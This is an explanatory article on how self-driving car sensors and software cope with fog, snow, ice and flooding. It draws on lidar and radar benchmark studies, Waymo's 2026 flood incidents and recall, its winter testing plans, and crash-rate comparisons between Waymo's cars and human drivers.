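A lidar detector can learn similar patterns from its training data. It learns how many points a car at 40 metres normally returns, so it may classify a sparser cluster as background. Its training data contains few clusters that weren't solid objects, so it may classify a swirl of snow as an obstacle. This is covariate shift, the change in inputs described in the first section, and it adds to the problems caused by the loss of signal.

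One remedy is to add bad weather to the training data. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) compared lidar detectors trained on clear scans, on computer-generated snow and on real snow, and found real bad-weather recordings the most valuable for training. But such weather is rare; Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog occurs in only 0.01% of typical North American driving. *AW-MoE* (2026) reports that training a single model on several kinds of weather made its performance unstable, because what improved it in one condition could harm it in another.

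Bijelic and colleagues fixed much of the fusion problem without training on bad weather. Their network measures the variation in each patch of sensor data and gives less weight to patches with little, such as a uniform grey area of an image. They also switched sensors off at random during training so that the network could not depend on any one of them. In dense fog, the network matched the camera-only detector on cars that were easy to detect and beat it by about three points on moderately difficult ones.

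### Real snow and sleet

The K-Radar dataset allows a different comparison because its training data include every kind of weather in the test. Its 35,000 frames are from South Korea, many from the province with the country's heaviest snowfall. Paek and colleagues trained a radar detector and a similar lidar detector to find cars. In a top-down view, the lidar detector scored 56.6 in normal weather and 57.8 in rain, but 23.1 in sleet and 30.8 in heavy snow. The radar detector scored between 56 and 61 in all four conditions.

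The lidar's performance collapsed mainly because of ice on the sensor. Sleet froze onto the front of the lidar, and heavy snow built up on the sensors within five minutes of driving, whereas rain ran off. Unfamiliarity can't easily explain the collapse, since the detector had trained on sleet and snow. The comparison somewhat favours radar, because where the lidar had lost an object, the people labelling the data relied on the radar picture and a dashboard camera. An object that the radar also missed was therefore more likely to go unlabelled.

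Better software has helped much more in good weather than in snow. A network can't recover an echo that never reached the sensor. The original lidar detector scored 52.3 in normal weather and 29.7 in heavy snow on the measure that includes height. *RADE-Net* (2026) compares newer lidar detectors on the same data, and one of them, CasA, scored 82.2 in normal weather but only 36.9 in heavy snow.

Detectors that combine sensors do better. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) used K-Radar to test a detector that combines camera, lidar and 4D radar, with a stricter rule for what counts as a match. Its bird's-eye-view score was 82.0 in normal weather, 82.6 in rain, 63.0 in sleet and 60.4 in heavy snow. Rain no longer reduced the score, but sleet and heavy snow still lowered it by around 20 points.

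The improvement depended on how the detector used its camera. When snow, rain or fog blocked the camera completely, simply adding it to a lidar-and-radar detector lowered the score from 59.0 to 55.6. Park and colleagues trained a small network to estimate how reliable each part of the image is and suppress the parts spoiled by weather, which brought the score back to 59.0. When the camera was only partly blocked, the same method raised the score from 78.4 to 82.1, so the clear parts of the image were still useful.

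### Does simulated weather match real weather?

Real storms are rare and hard to label, so many researchers add artificial weather to clear recordings. This also lets them change the weather while keeping the scene the same, which Bijelic and colleagues could not do. *ACDC* (2021) comes closer with real weather, recording the same places in good and bad conditions, but only with a camera.

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) applied 27 kinds of artificial damage, including snow, rain and fog, to three public datasets and tested 24 detectors. On one dataset, nuScenes, simulated snow cut the score of a leading camera-only detector from 41.7 to 5.7. A lidar-only detector fell from 59.3 to 55.9, and one that combined cameras and lidar fell from 68.5 to 62.8.

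This looks like the reverse of the European fog results, where the camera kept working and the lidar failed. That is partly because these detectors had to locate each object in three dimensions, which is hard from images alone. Dong and colleagues also simulated snow with physical models for the lidar but visual effects for the camera, and nothing ensures that the two represent the same snowstorm. Their results are better evidence about how detectors using the same type of sensor compare than about which sensor is best in snow.

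On KITTI, an older dataset recorded mostly in good weather, simulated snow cut the best lidar-only detector's score from 84.4 to 52.4. Dong and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on nuScenes performed better in snow because nuScenes contains some rain. But the two datasets use different scoring rules, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Tests in simulated weather are a fairly good guide to which detectors are more robust in real weather. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) found that camera models that did better on artificially damaged images also did better in real rain, snow and fog. Dong and colleagues report that their simulated weather gave results consistent with those from real weather.

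Although the rankings agree, simulated fog is not a good substitute for real fog in training. When Hahner and colleagues trained five lidar detectors with their simulated fog, all five improved at finding cars in real dense fog, but only by one to five points. The detectors had scored about 35 to 43 points lower in dense fog than in clear weather. Calculating fog from visibility alone, without modelling droplet sizes, also makes detectors look better in dense fog than they should, according to *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024).

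Results from simulated and real snow differ more sharply. Yang and Bos tested five lidar detectors on data recorded in real snow in Michigan and found that they got better at detecting cars as the snow got heavier. The same trend appeared in the *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset* (2020), recorded around Waterloo, Ontario. Simulations typically predict that detection gets steadily worse as snow gets heavier.

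When Yang and Bos filtered the falling flakes out of the Michigan scans, scores rose by 6.7 points on average, but they still tended to be higher in heavier snow. Cars in heavier snow also returned more lidar points. Yang and Bos think this is because a layer of snow makes a car larger and scatters light in all directions, while clean paint deflects much of it away from the sensor. Most simulators add falling snow without covering the cars in it.

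The study doesn't show that lidar works well in heavy snow. It covered only cars, which collect a thick layer of snow on their roofs, unlike pedestrians. It also measured snowfall by counting the flakes that the lidar detected, so a lidar with ice over its window might have recorded heavy snow as light. The Korean results are compatible with the study's, because snow on another car can strengthen that car's echo, while snow on the lidar blocks it.

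### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar?

Tesla stopped using radar for its driving software in 2021 and switched it off in older cars that had it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued at the time that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. If the camera shows an empty road and the radar detects an obstacle, the software has to choose between them. When the camera is usually right, using the radar could add more errors than it removes. Musk also argued that humans drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough.

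The concern about conflicting sensors is reasonable, since an older radar that can't tell a bridge from a stopped truck may well cause needless braking. Simple fusion made detectors worse in European fog, where the lidar was faulty, and in Korean snow, where the camera was. But in both cases the researchers removed most or all of the harm by teaching the software to discount bad data, and they kept the benefit of the extra sensors in other conditions. A disagreement between sensors can also reveal that one of them has failed, which a car with only cameras has fewer ways to detect.

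People can drive by sight, but that doesn't show that today's cameras and software can match human sight, and people also crash in fog. Jalopnik asks why a car shouldn't use sensors that work better than human eyes, and points to crashes under federal investigation in which Tesla's supervised software lost track of a vehicle ahead, or never detected it, in poor visibility. Radar is well suited to detecting a vehicle ahead in fog. Lidar lost more than half its score in the European fog, so Jalopnik overstates the case when it says such conditions have little effect on lidar.

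When Park and colleagues added lidar data to an existing camera-and-radar detector, its score across all weather rose from 41.5 to 66.4, and its score in heavy snow rose from 40.4 to 49.1. These were research detectors with modest training sets, whereas Tesla can train on far more video than any university. A fair test would compare a commercial system with and without the extra sensors on the same roads in the same storms, but no company has published one. For now, the evidence favours the extra sensors, as long as the software can detect when each of them is failing.

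### What extra sensors cannot fix

Sensors back each other up reliably only if they fail at different times. If a camera and a lidar each missed one stalled car in ten, and their misses were independent, together they would miss one in a hundred. In heavy snow the misses are not independent, because snow covers both sensors at once. In the Korean recordings, this left the car relying mainly on radar, which gives a coarse and cluttered view of the road ahead. Heaters, wipers and air jets may help such a car more than another sensor that the same slush will cover.

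Each added sensor also has to stay aligned with the others. If a bump shifts the lidar slightly, its points no longer match the right parts of the camera image. When Dong and colleagues simulated this misalignment on the KITTI dataset, the score of one camera-and-lidar detector fell from 85.9 to 43.0. On another dataset, nuScenes, a detector with a different design lost almost none of its score, so the effect depends heavily on how the software combines the data.

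Adding more sensors does not correct a bad interpretation or a bad decision. A car can have excellent data on a row of cones and still drive between them. None of the three types of sensor can detect a lane line through packed snow or directly measure how well the tyres will grip. Bijelic and colleagues fitted their test car with a separate sensor for road friction.

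## Why do cars go wrong on flooded and snow-covered roads even when they see them?

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the software detected water that the car might not be able to get through, but the car slowed and kept going. The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

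Better sensors would not have kept the car out of the water, because its sensors had already detected it. According to Waymo, the car identified the hazard correctly but chose the wrong action. There is some doubt about this, because the water is described in the report only as "potentially" untraversable. If the software had estimated the chance of that at 2%, for example, it misread the hazard by underestimating the danger. Waymo left blank the field on the form for the cause of the defect.

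The report limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", where a car may slow but not stop for a flooded lane. Waymo doesn't explain why the road's speed matters. One possible reason is that a car that stops in a fast lane may get hit from behind, so the software may have required stronger evidence of danger before stopping there. That would be the same kind of ranking problem Waymo suspected on closed freeway lanes.

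### Why slowing down was not enough

Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, because at high speed a tyre can't push water aside fast enough and starts to ride on top of it. A driving system that slows down more when there is more water will do well on almost every wet road.

The danger in a flood comes from the water's depth and current, which slowing down doesn't change. A slower car just spends longer in the water. At some depth, the right response changes from slowing down to not driving in at all, and the car has to judge whether the water is that deep.

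Fairly shallow water can float a car. If a car were a watertight box 4.7 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, with its floor 15 centimetres above the road, each 10 centimetres of water above the floor would support about 890 kilograms. An electric car weighing 2.2 tonnes would float when the water was about 25 centimetres above its floor, or 40 centimetres above the road. Real cars leak, so they may float in slightly deeper water. But the tyres carry less of the car's weight as the water rises, so they lose grip well before the car floats, and a current can then push it sideways.

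The car can't directly measure how deep floodwater is. Its cameras record the colour of the surface and the reflections on it, and most of its laser pulses bounce off the water and away from the car. Brown water 10 centimetres deep looks much like brown water a metre deep. Water that looks shallow can also hide stalled vehicles, washed-out pavement or a fast current, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

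A car could estimate the water's depth indirectly. Still water is level, so a car whose map stores road heights could compare the height of the road at the water's edge with its height at the bottom of the dip. If the edge is 60 centimetres higher, the water at the bottom is about 60 centimetres deep. The car could also check how far the water comes up the wheels of other vehicles. But the first method fails if the flood has washed away part of the road, and the second works only if another vehicle has already driven in. Waymo's recall report does not mention depth.

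### A remedy that depended on the forecast

On 24 April, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the software in 3,791 vehicles, which was every car with a fifth- or sixth-generation driving system that could operate without a driver. Pope and Salazar (2026) explain in *Waymo issues software recall for all its vehicles* that the company did not recall the vehicles themselves. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) misunderstands the word "recall" and says that Waymo pulled all of these cars from service.

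The whole fleet had received an interim remedy on the day of the flood. It added weather-related limits on where and when the cars could drive and changed their maps, to keep them off faster roads that were likely to flood. As the recall report describes it, the remedy did not change what a car would do if it met a flood anyway. The final remedy was still in development on 11 May, when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

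These limits work only if somebody predicts the flood. On 20 May, a sudden storm hit Atlanta, and an empty Waymo car stopped in deep water in Midtown. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage showing the water almost up to the car's headlights. The April limits were also aimed at higher-speed roads, so they may not have applied to this city street.

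On a second Atlanta ride the same day, a Waymo car drove through flooded roads several times before leaving its passenger, Atlanta Journal-Constitution reporter Rachael Knudsen, stranded, according to AccuWeather. This ride is harder to blame on a late warning, because a sudden storm may explain why the car was out in the rain but not why it kept driving into water after the first flooded street.

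Waymo stopped its Atlanta service after the storm. By that Friday it had also paused service in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because severe weather was forecast. AccuWeather also lists Nashville.

Service took longest to return in San Antonio. Waymo's cars were driving there again without passengers in May, but customers could not ride until 17 September, according to *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* (Karlis, 2026). Even then, they had to join a waiting list. The local television station KSAT reported that the service opened to everyone on 14 October.

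By then Waymo had made its weather alerts react faster and updated the software to detect floodwater better and adjust the car's route, according to CultureMap San Antonio. Faster alerts would help in a storm like Atlanta's. The car in San Antonio had detected the water, so better detection alone wouldn't have saved it, and the routing change is more relevant.

### Stuck in San Francisco

On Wednesday 18 November, 2.31 inches of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, nearly as much as the city normally gets in all of November. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, a spokesperson said, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). The company suspended service shortly after 11 a.m., but by then some of its cars were blocking traffic. Mayor Daniel Lurie said at least five had got stuck on flooded streets.

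One Waymo car sat at the corner of Oak and Cole Streets, holding up traffic in the lane with the least water. Another, carrying passenger Amy Gutiérrez, stopped at a flooded intersection on Fell Street, and Waymo's staff took half an hour to move it remotely into the right-hand lane. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes another that stopped in a flooded crosswalk, so other drivers had to go around it.

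This looks like the opposite of the San Antonio error, with cars stopping at water that other drivers were crossing. That is probably what happened at Oak and Cole. But Infobae describes a car on Bayshore Boulevard as disabled in a flooded stretch, which sounds more like a car that drove into the water and got stuck. Engadget doesn't say whether the cars were unable to go on or their software had stopped them. San Francisco may have had both errors on the same morning.

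The two errors are linked, because a car that can't judge depth well can avoid one of them only by making more of the other. Suppose that during a storm a fleet meets 1,000 stretches of standing water, and 10 of them are too deep to cross. With a bold setting, the cars stop for 8 of the deep stretches and for 50 of the shallow ones, so two cars end up in a flood. With a cautious setting, they stop for all 10 deep stretches but also for 300 shallow ones. Saving two cars has then cost 250 extra stops. (These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published the real ones.)

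The cautious setting is the better choice, since a flood can drown a passenger and a blocked lane usually causes only a delay. But the delays are worse than they seem, because the cars all stop in the same few hours, when ambulances and fire engines are busiest, and often at the same low-lying intersections.

To reduce both errors at once, developers have to improve the car's estimate of depth or give it a better option than stopping. A human driver who decides against crossing will usually turn round or pull over before reaching the water. The rules for automated driving don't necessarily require this. In the European Union, a vehicle must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre when it reaches the edge of its approved weather conditions, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Stopping in the middle of a flooded crosswalk may well meet that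 requirement.

### Staying off the road

A company can avoid both errors by keeping its cars parked. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before the next storms arrived. It cited the rain forecast, the year's highest tides and the city's safety advice, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The company gave no return date and said it would resume service gradually as the weather improved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*.

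The pause was easy to justify because the city had asked everyone to avoid unnecessary travel. But parking the vehicles whenever the weather looks doubtful gets expensive for a business that runs all year. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks on highways in the southern United States, reported that bad weather limited its driverless work in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025 (*4Q25 Shareholder Letter*, 2026).

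Aurora's trucks can now run without a driver in rain, fog and heavy wind. Trucking Dive (2025) reported that approval for rain and wind, planned for slightly earlier, had been delayed to a software release in January 2026. In May, Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) still listed "more severe rain" among the conditions its next release would cover. In a dust storm, the trucks slow down and, if necessary, pull over or leave the highway.

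The word "driverless" can mislead here. According to *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* (Jacobs, 2026), only 10 of Aurora's 30 trucks ran fully driverless early in 2026, and many carried a human observer because truck makers such as Paccar required one.

### When snow moves the lanes

Snow, by contrast, usually leaves the road passable, but the car can no longer find its lane in the normal way because snow hides the painted lines and then the kerbs. It may also half cover signs. Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, has said that robotaxis could have difficulty interpreting such signs and markings unless developers have trained them on examples, according to SlashGear's *Waymo's Next Big Test Is Coming* (2025).

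A stored map helps with some of this. If it records a stop sign at a corner, the car can stop there even when snow covers the sign. In a construction zone, however, the same trust in the map causes mistakes. The software therefore has to rely on the map more when snow hides the road and less when a crew has changed it, and during winter roadworks it may have to do both on the same street.

A correct map can also send the car to the wrong place on the road. On a snowy street with three lanes, the first few drivers guess where the lanes are and everyone else follows their tyre tracks. The street may end up with two lanes, neither of which matches the paint underneath. A car that keeps exactly to its mapped lane would then straddle the two sets of tracks, between drivers who don't expect it there.

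This resembles the concept shift that occurs when cones lead traffic across a painted line. A system that uses the whole scene can handle it by following other cars and their tracks. Waymo says its software draws on the behaviour of other road users and adapts to blocked roads and changing surfaces.

Snow can also cause errors in the car's estimate of its own position. A kerb is a useful landmark for localisation because it shows how far across the road the car is. Suppose the car is in the centre of its lane with the kerb 3 metres to its right, and a plough has left a snowbank whose face is only 2 metres away. If the software mistakes the face of the bank for the kerb, it calculates that the car is a metre further to the right than it really is. The car would then move a metre to the left to correct this. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 2 metres wide has only 75 centimetres to spare on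 each side, so it would cross the line by 25 centimetres.

The car can avoid this mistake by using landmarks that stand above the snow, such as buildings, traffic lights and poles. City centres have plenty of these, but open roads between fields have few. The software also has to detect that the kerb is no longer a reliable landmark, which is difficult when a snowbank has a clean, solid edge in roughly the same place.

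Snowbanks also make it harder to drop passengers off. Waymo says its cars can already recognise snowbanks and steer round them, but its engineers were still working on where to let passengers out, according to *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (Hunt, 2026). A passenger who arrives beside a snowbank can press a button in the app to make the car pull further ahead. Waymo is also studying how each city clears its snow, because that determines which streets close and which get ploughed.

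### Estimating grip

The most dangerous property of a winter road is one that the car can't see. Grip is described by a friction coefficient, μ, which is the largest braking force the tyres can produce divided by the weight of the car. The distance a car needs to stop from speed *v* is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2μ*g*)

where *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The table shows the result for a car travelling at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres per second) with a delay of half a second, using typical values of μ.

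| Surface | μ | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 7 m | 13 m | 20 m |
| Packed snow | 0.25 | 7 m | 37 m | 43 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 7 m | 92 m | 98 m |

A car that first detects a row of cones 80 metres ahead can't stop in time on ice, even if its software recognises the closure at once, because it needs 98 metres to stop. On a dry road it would need only 20 metres, but to stop in that distance on ice it would have to be travelling at about 13 miles an hour. Faster computing helps very little, because the car covers only 7 of the 98 metres during the delay before it brakes.

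Swerving isn't a good alternative, since steering relies on the same grip. At 30 miles an hour, the tightest curve the car can follow has a radius of about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 183 metres on ice.

A wrong estimate of grip can therefore cause a crash even when the sensors track the car ahead perfectly. For example, software that mistakes ice for packed snow might start braking 43 metres from a stopped car, having calculated that this is just enough distance to stop. The self-driving car would instead hit the stopped car at about 23 miles an hour.

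Cameras can help with the estimate, and Waymo says its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road. But black ice is a thin, clear layer that looks like wet asphalt. Frances Zhu, a researcher at the Colorado School of Mines, has called it "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors" (Alaska News, *Self-driving cars are coming to Alaska to practice in the snow*, 2026).

Waymo's cars also measure traction under each wheel and adjust their speed, acceleration and braking when they detect less of it. But they can measure only the patch of road already under the wheels. They also get little information at a steady speed, because a tyre has to push against the road before the car can tell how much grip there is. Drivers tap the brakes on an empty winter road for the same reason.

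Waymo's cars share the locations of slippery spots, according to SlashGear, so the first car to slip can warn the others. The warning comes too late for that first car, and ice can form or melt before the next one arrives, but human drivers get nothing as good from strangers on the same road. Waymo will also fit snow tyres, which grip better and so shorten braking distances on snow and ice.

### Where winter service stands

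Waymo has tested in snow for years. Its cars have driven in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, and in April 2026 they were back in Truckee, California, with a human safety driver, according to KUNR's *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification* (2026). But by October 2025 Waymo had driven only tens of thousands of miles in snow, a tiny share of its total, which has since passed 300 million miles. According to Alaska News, Waymo's published safety data through June 2026 includes no snow, so its good safety record comes from other weather.

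Denver is the first city with regular heavy snow where Waymo carries the public. CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* reports that the company began inviting riders from a sign-up list on 1 September 2026, in an area of 60 square miles. Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, according to The Next Web, compared with under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city in Waymo's service.

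Waymo had brought its cars to Denver a year earlier to practise, but the city then had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century, Westword reported. Waymo replied that the whole fleet benefits from what each car learns, including in snowstorms in Minneapolis. That is reasonable for skills such as recognising slush, but less so for local knowledge, such as which Denver streets the ploughs reach last.

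A company can launch self-driving cars in a snowy city without carrying passengers when it snows. In late November, the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was still testing its vehicles in winter conditions. According to Alaska News, a trained person sits in the driver's seat while the company checks how well its system copes in snowy cities. Waymo plans to reduce or suspend service in conditions where its system hasn't yet passed testing, and it has warned that pauses may last "for hours or even days". Denver could therefore have no service on the days when people least want to drive.

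Waymo has started testing cars in Detroit with nobody behind the wheel, and its own employees will be the first passengers. Tesla is also bringing its robotaxi technology to the Detroit area, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). If both companies operate there this winter, Tesla's camera-only cars and Waymo's cars with radar and lidar will drive the same roads in the same storms. Comparing them could provide some of the missing evidence about which approach copes better with snow, if the companies publish how often their cars stopped, needed help or stayed parked.

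Waymo announced on 5 November that it would run closed-course tests in Alaska and collect data there in heavy snowfall. It did not name a city, but the governor, Mike Dunleavy, pointed to Fairbanks, and a resident photographed Waymo test cars near the airport there on 14 November (Herbert, 2026, *But can it swing through a coffee hut?*). A specialist sits at the wheel during the tests, according to RedState's *Robotaxis in Fairbanks?* (2026).

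Fairbanks gets less snow than Buffalo, New York, where Waymo tested in the winter of 2023–24, but snow covers the ground in Fairbanks for about half the year. That gives the cars much more time on packed snow and roads with hidden lane lines. The city also has less than four hours of daylight at the winter solstice, and car exhaust freezes into fog at about 30 below zero Fahrenheit.

Steven Waslander, a robotics professor at the University of Toronto who studies winter driving, said in February that no commercial automated service was operating in winter conditions or freezing rain, but that his group's research had found many winter conditions "reasonably manageable". Both statements can be true because a light dusting of snow on a ploughed street is much easier for a car to handle than black ice. A company that wants to run all winter has to be able to tell which of these conditions its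 cars are approaching.

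## What has real-world experience bought?

Waymo's cars have driven more miles without a human driver than any other company's in the United States, but they still entered closed lanes and floodwater. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million such miles, according to Waymo, or about 350 times what a person would drive in 60 years at 13,000 miles a year. If real-world experience makes AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions, these cars should handle such conditions reliably.

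### The grounding hypothesis

The argument for real-world experience is that AI systems are brittle because they have learned from text or simulation, without contact with the things they deal with. Sensors provide some of that contact, and acting and being affected by the consequences provides the rest. On this view, a system grounded in this way should cope better with unfamiliar situations.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the underlying problem in 1990 with a learner who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary (retold in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023). Every definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never gets from the words to the things they name. Harnad thought symbolic AI programs were stuck in the same way. He proposed tying their symbols to sensory representations, such as the shapes that objects project onto a sensor.

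In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Bisk and colleagues went beyond sensing to acting. They argued that much of what people know about the physical world is intuitive and may be impossible to put into words. They cited evidence that children struggle to apply what they learn from books and tablets to the three-dimensional world. That is a failure under distribution shift, and practice with real objects would presumably help.

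A driverless car senses the world, acts in it and faces the consequences. But the hypothesis that systems are brittle because they lack contact with the world has a logical gap. That lack may be only one cause of brittleness, and fixing it would leave any others in place.

### Meaning and robustness are different things

People who say that AI needs grounding often merge two claims. The first, which Harnad's argument is about, is that contact with the world gives a system's internal states meaning. The second is that this contact makes the system robust.

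Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how the problem applies to neural networks, which compute with long lists of numbers, called vectors, instead of symbols. They find researchers using "grounding" in five senses:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to representations of sights, sounds and movements.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words.
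- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to settle on a shared meaning.
- Epistemic grounding connects a word to entries in a store of knowledge.

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations only to each other, not to the world. Even a camera image is a representation, so we still need to explain what makes it an image *of* a cone.

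Their answer draws on two conditions that most philosophical theories of representation share. First, an internal state must carry information about a thing, and the system must use that information. Second, the state must have a history, in evolution or in training, that gave it the function of tracking that thing. Suppose a signal inside a car's network rises when cones are in view, and training strengthened the signal because it helped the network predict where traffic would go. The signal then has the function of registering cones. If it stays low in front of a real cone, that is an error, and only a state with meaning can be in error.

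On this account, a representation that has meaning can always be wrong. A network can have a well-grounded representation of cones and still miss one in the rain. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a related doubt about language models by asking what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that a body and several senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have extremely rich sensory data, but it would learn only from other people's dealings with the world. A driving model trained on recordings of human drivers learns in much the same way.

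The best public evidence on whether experience makes a self-driving car robust comes from crash records.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the main peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo took the company's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires. For the human benchmark, they combined police crash records with state estimates of miles driven, matching vehicle types, road types and locations to Waymo's.

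Of the 11 crash types examined, collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest total reduction. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer of these collisions with a reported injury (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag went off (76% to 98%). The reductions in injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also statistically significant. No crash type was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

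Waymo's newest figures cover nearly five times as many miles. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Allowing for random variation in the count of 183, the true reduction is somewhere between 79% and 85%, if the benchmark is right.

Crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and crashes with a serious injury or a death fell by 95%. The 95% figure is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99% from random variation alone. Waymo also lacks police reports for some crashes and marks their severity as unknown.

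The table compares Waymo's injury crashes of each main type with the number the benchmark predicts for human drivers over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
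| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because other drivers cause most of them by hitting a Waymo car from behind. In an independent study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). Better software can prevent only some of the crashes caused by the driver behind, although a car that brakes unnecessarily makes them harder for that driver to avoid.

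The independent study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that IIHS researchers read the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and non-crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68% lower than for human drivers in the same places. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

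### Who computes the human benchmark?

Waymo calculates its own figures, and it has to make several choices that affect the result. It publishes the data, so outsiders can check those choices.

The biggest correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes to compensate. Without that correction, the benchmark would drop from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The overall finding doesn't depend on the correction, because Waymo makes none for airbag crashes or serious injuries, and the reductions there are at least as large.

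Waymo also weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. That seems fair, since dense districts generally have more crashes per mile, and a citywide average would make a taxi company that works downtown look less safe by comparison. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't yet adjust for the hours its taxis work because the human mileage data are annual averages. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that the company has two newer peer-reviewed studies on how time and location affect crash risk. Quartz (2026) describes the existing comparison as one with people driving identical routes, which overstates how closely the two are matched.

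Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so 3.3 is the fair human figure. Using 1.9 instead makes the human rate look about 40% lower than it is.

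The estimates for single cities are much less certain than the overall result. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer crashes for Waymo, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures measure different things, and Streetsblog USA suggests that IIHS's lower figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes than police elsewhere, the city's human drivers will look safer than they are. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more crashes for Waymo in a small sample, while Waymo's later data show 84% fewer injury crashes.

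The benchmark is also an average that includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A sober, attentive driver would be a higher standard, but Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. It can compare its cars with people in newer vehicles, which have better safety features. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models, and 92% fewer than drivers overall. The age of other people's cars therefore explains very little of the gap.

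### What the miles leave out

Waymo's safety figures exclude freeways, both from its own miles and from the human benchmark, so they leave out the 24 entries into closed freeway lanes. Those entries wouldn't have shown up anyway, since none led to a reported collision. A crash rate doesn't include cases where a car completely misreads a road but doesn't crash.

The figures also cover only five metropolitan areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They exclude San Antonio, where the flood swept a car into a creek. None of the five gets much snow. Quartz reports that analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped.

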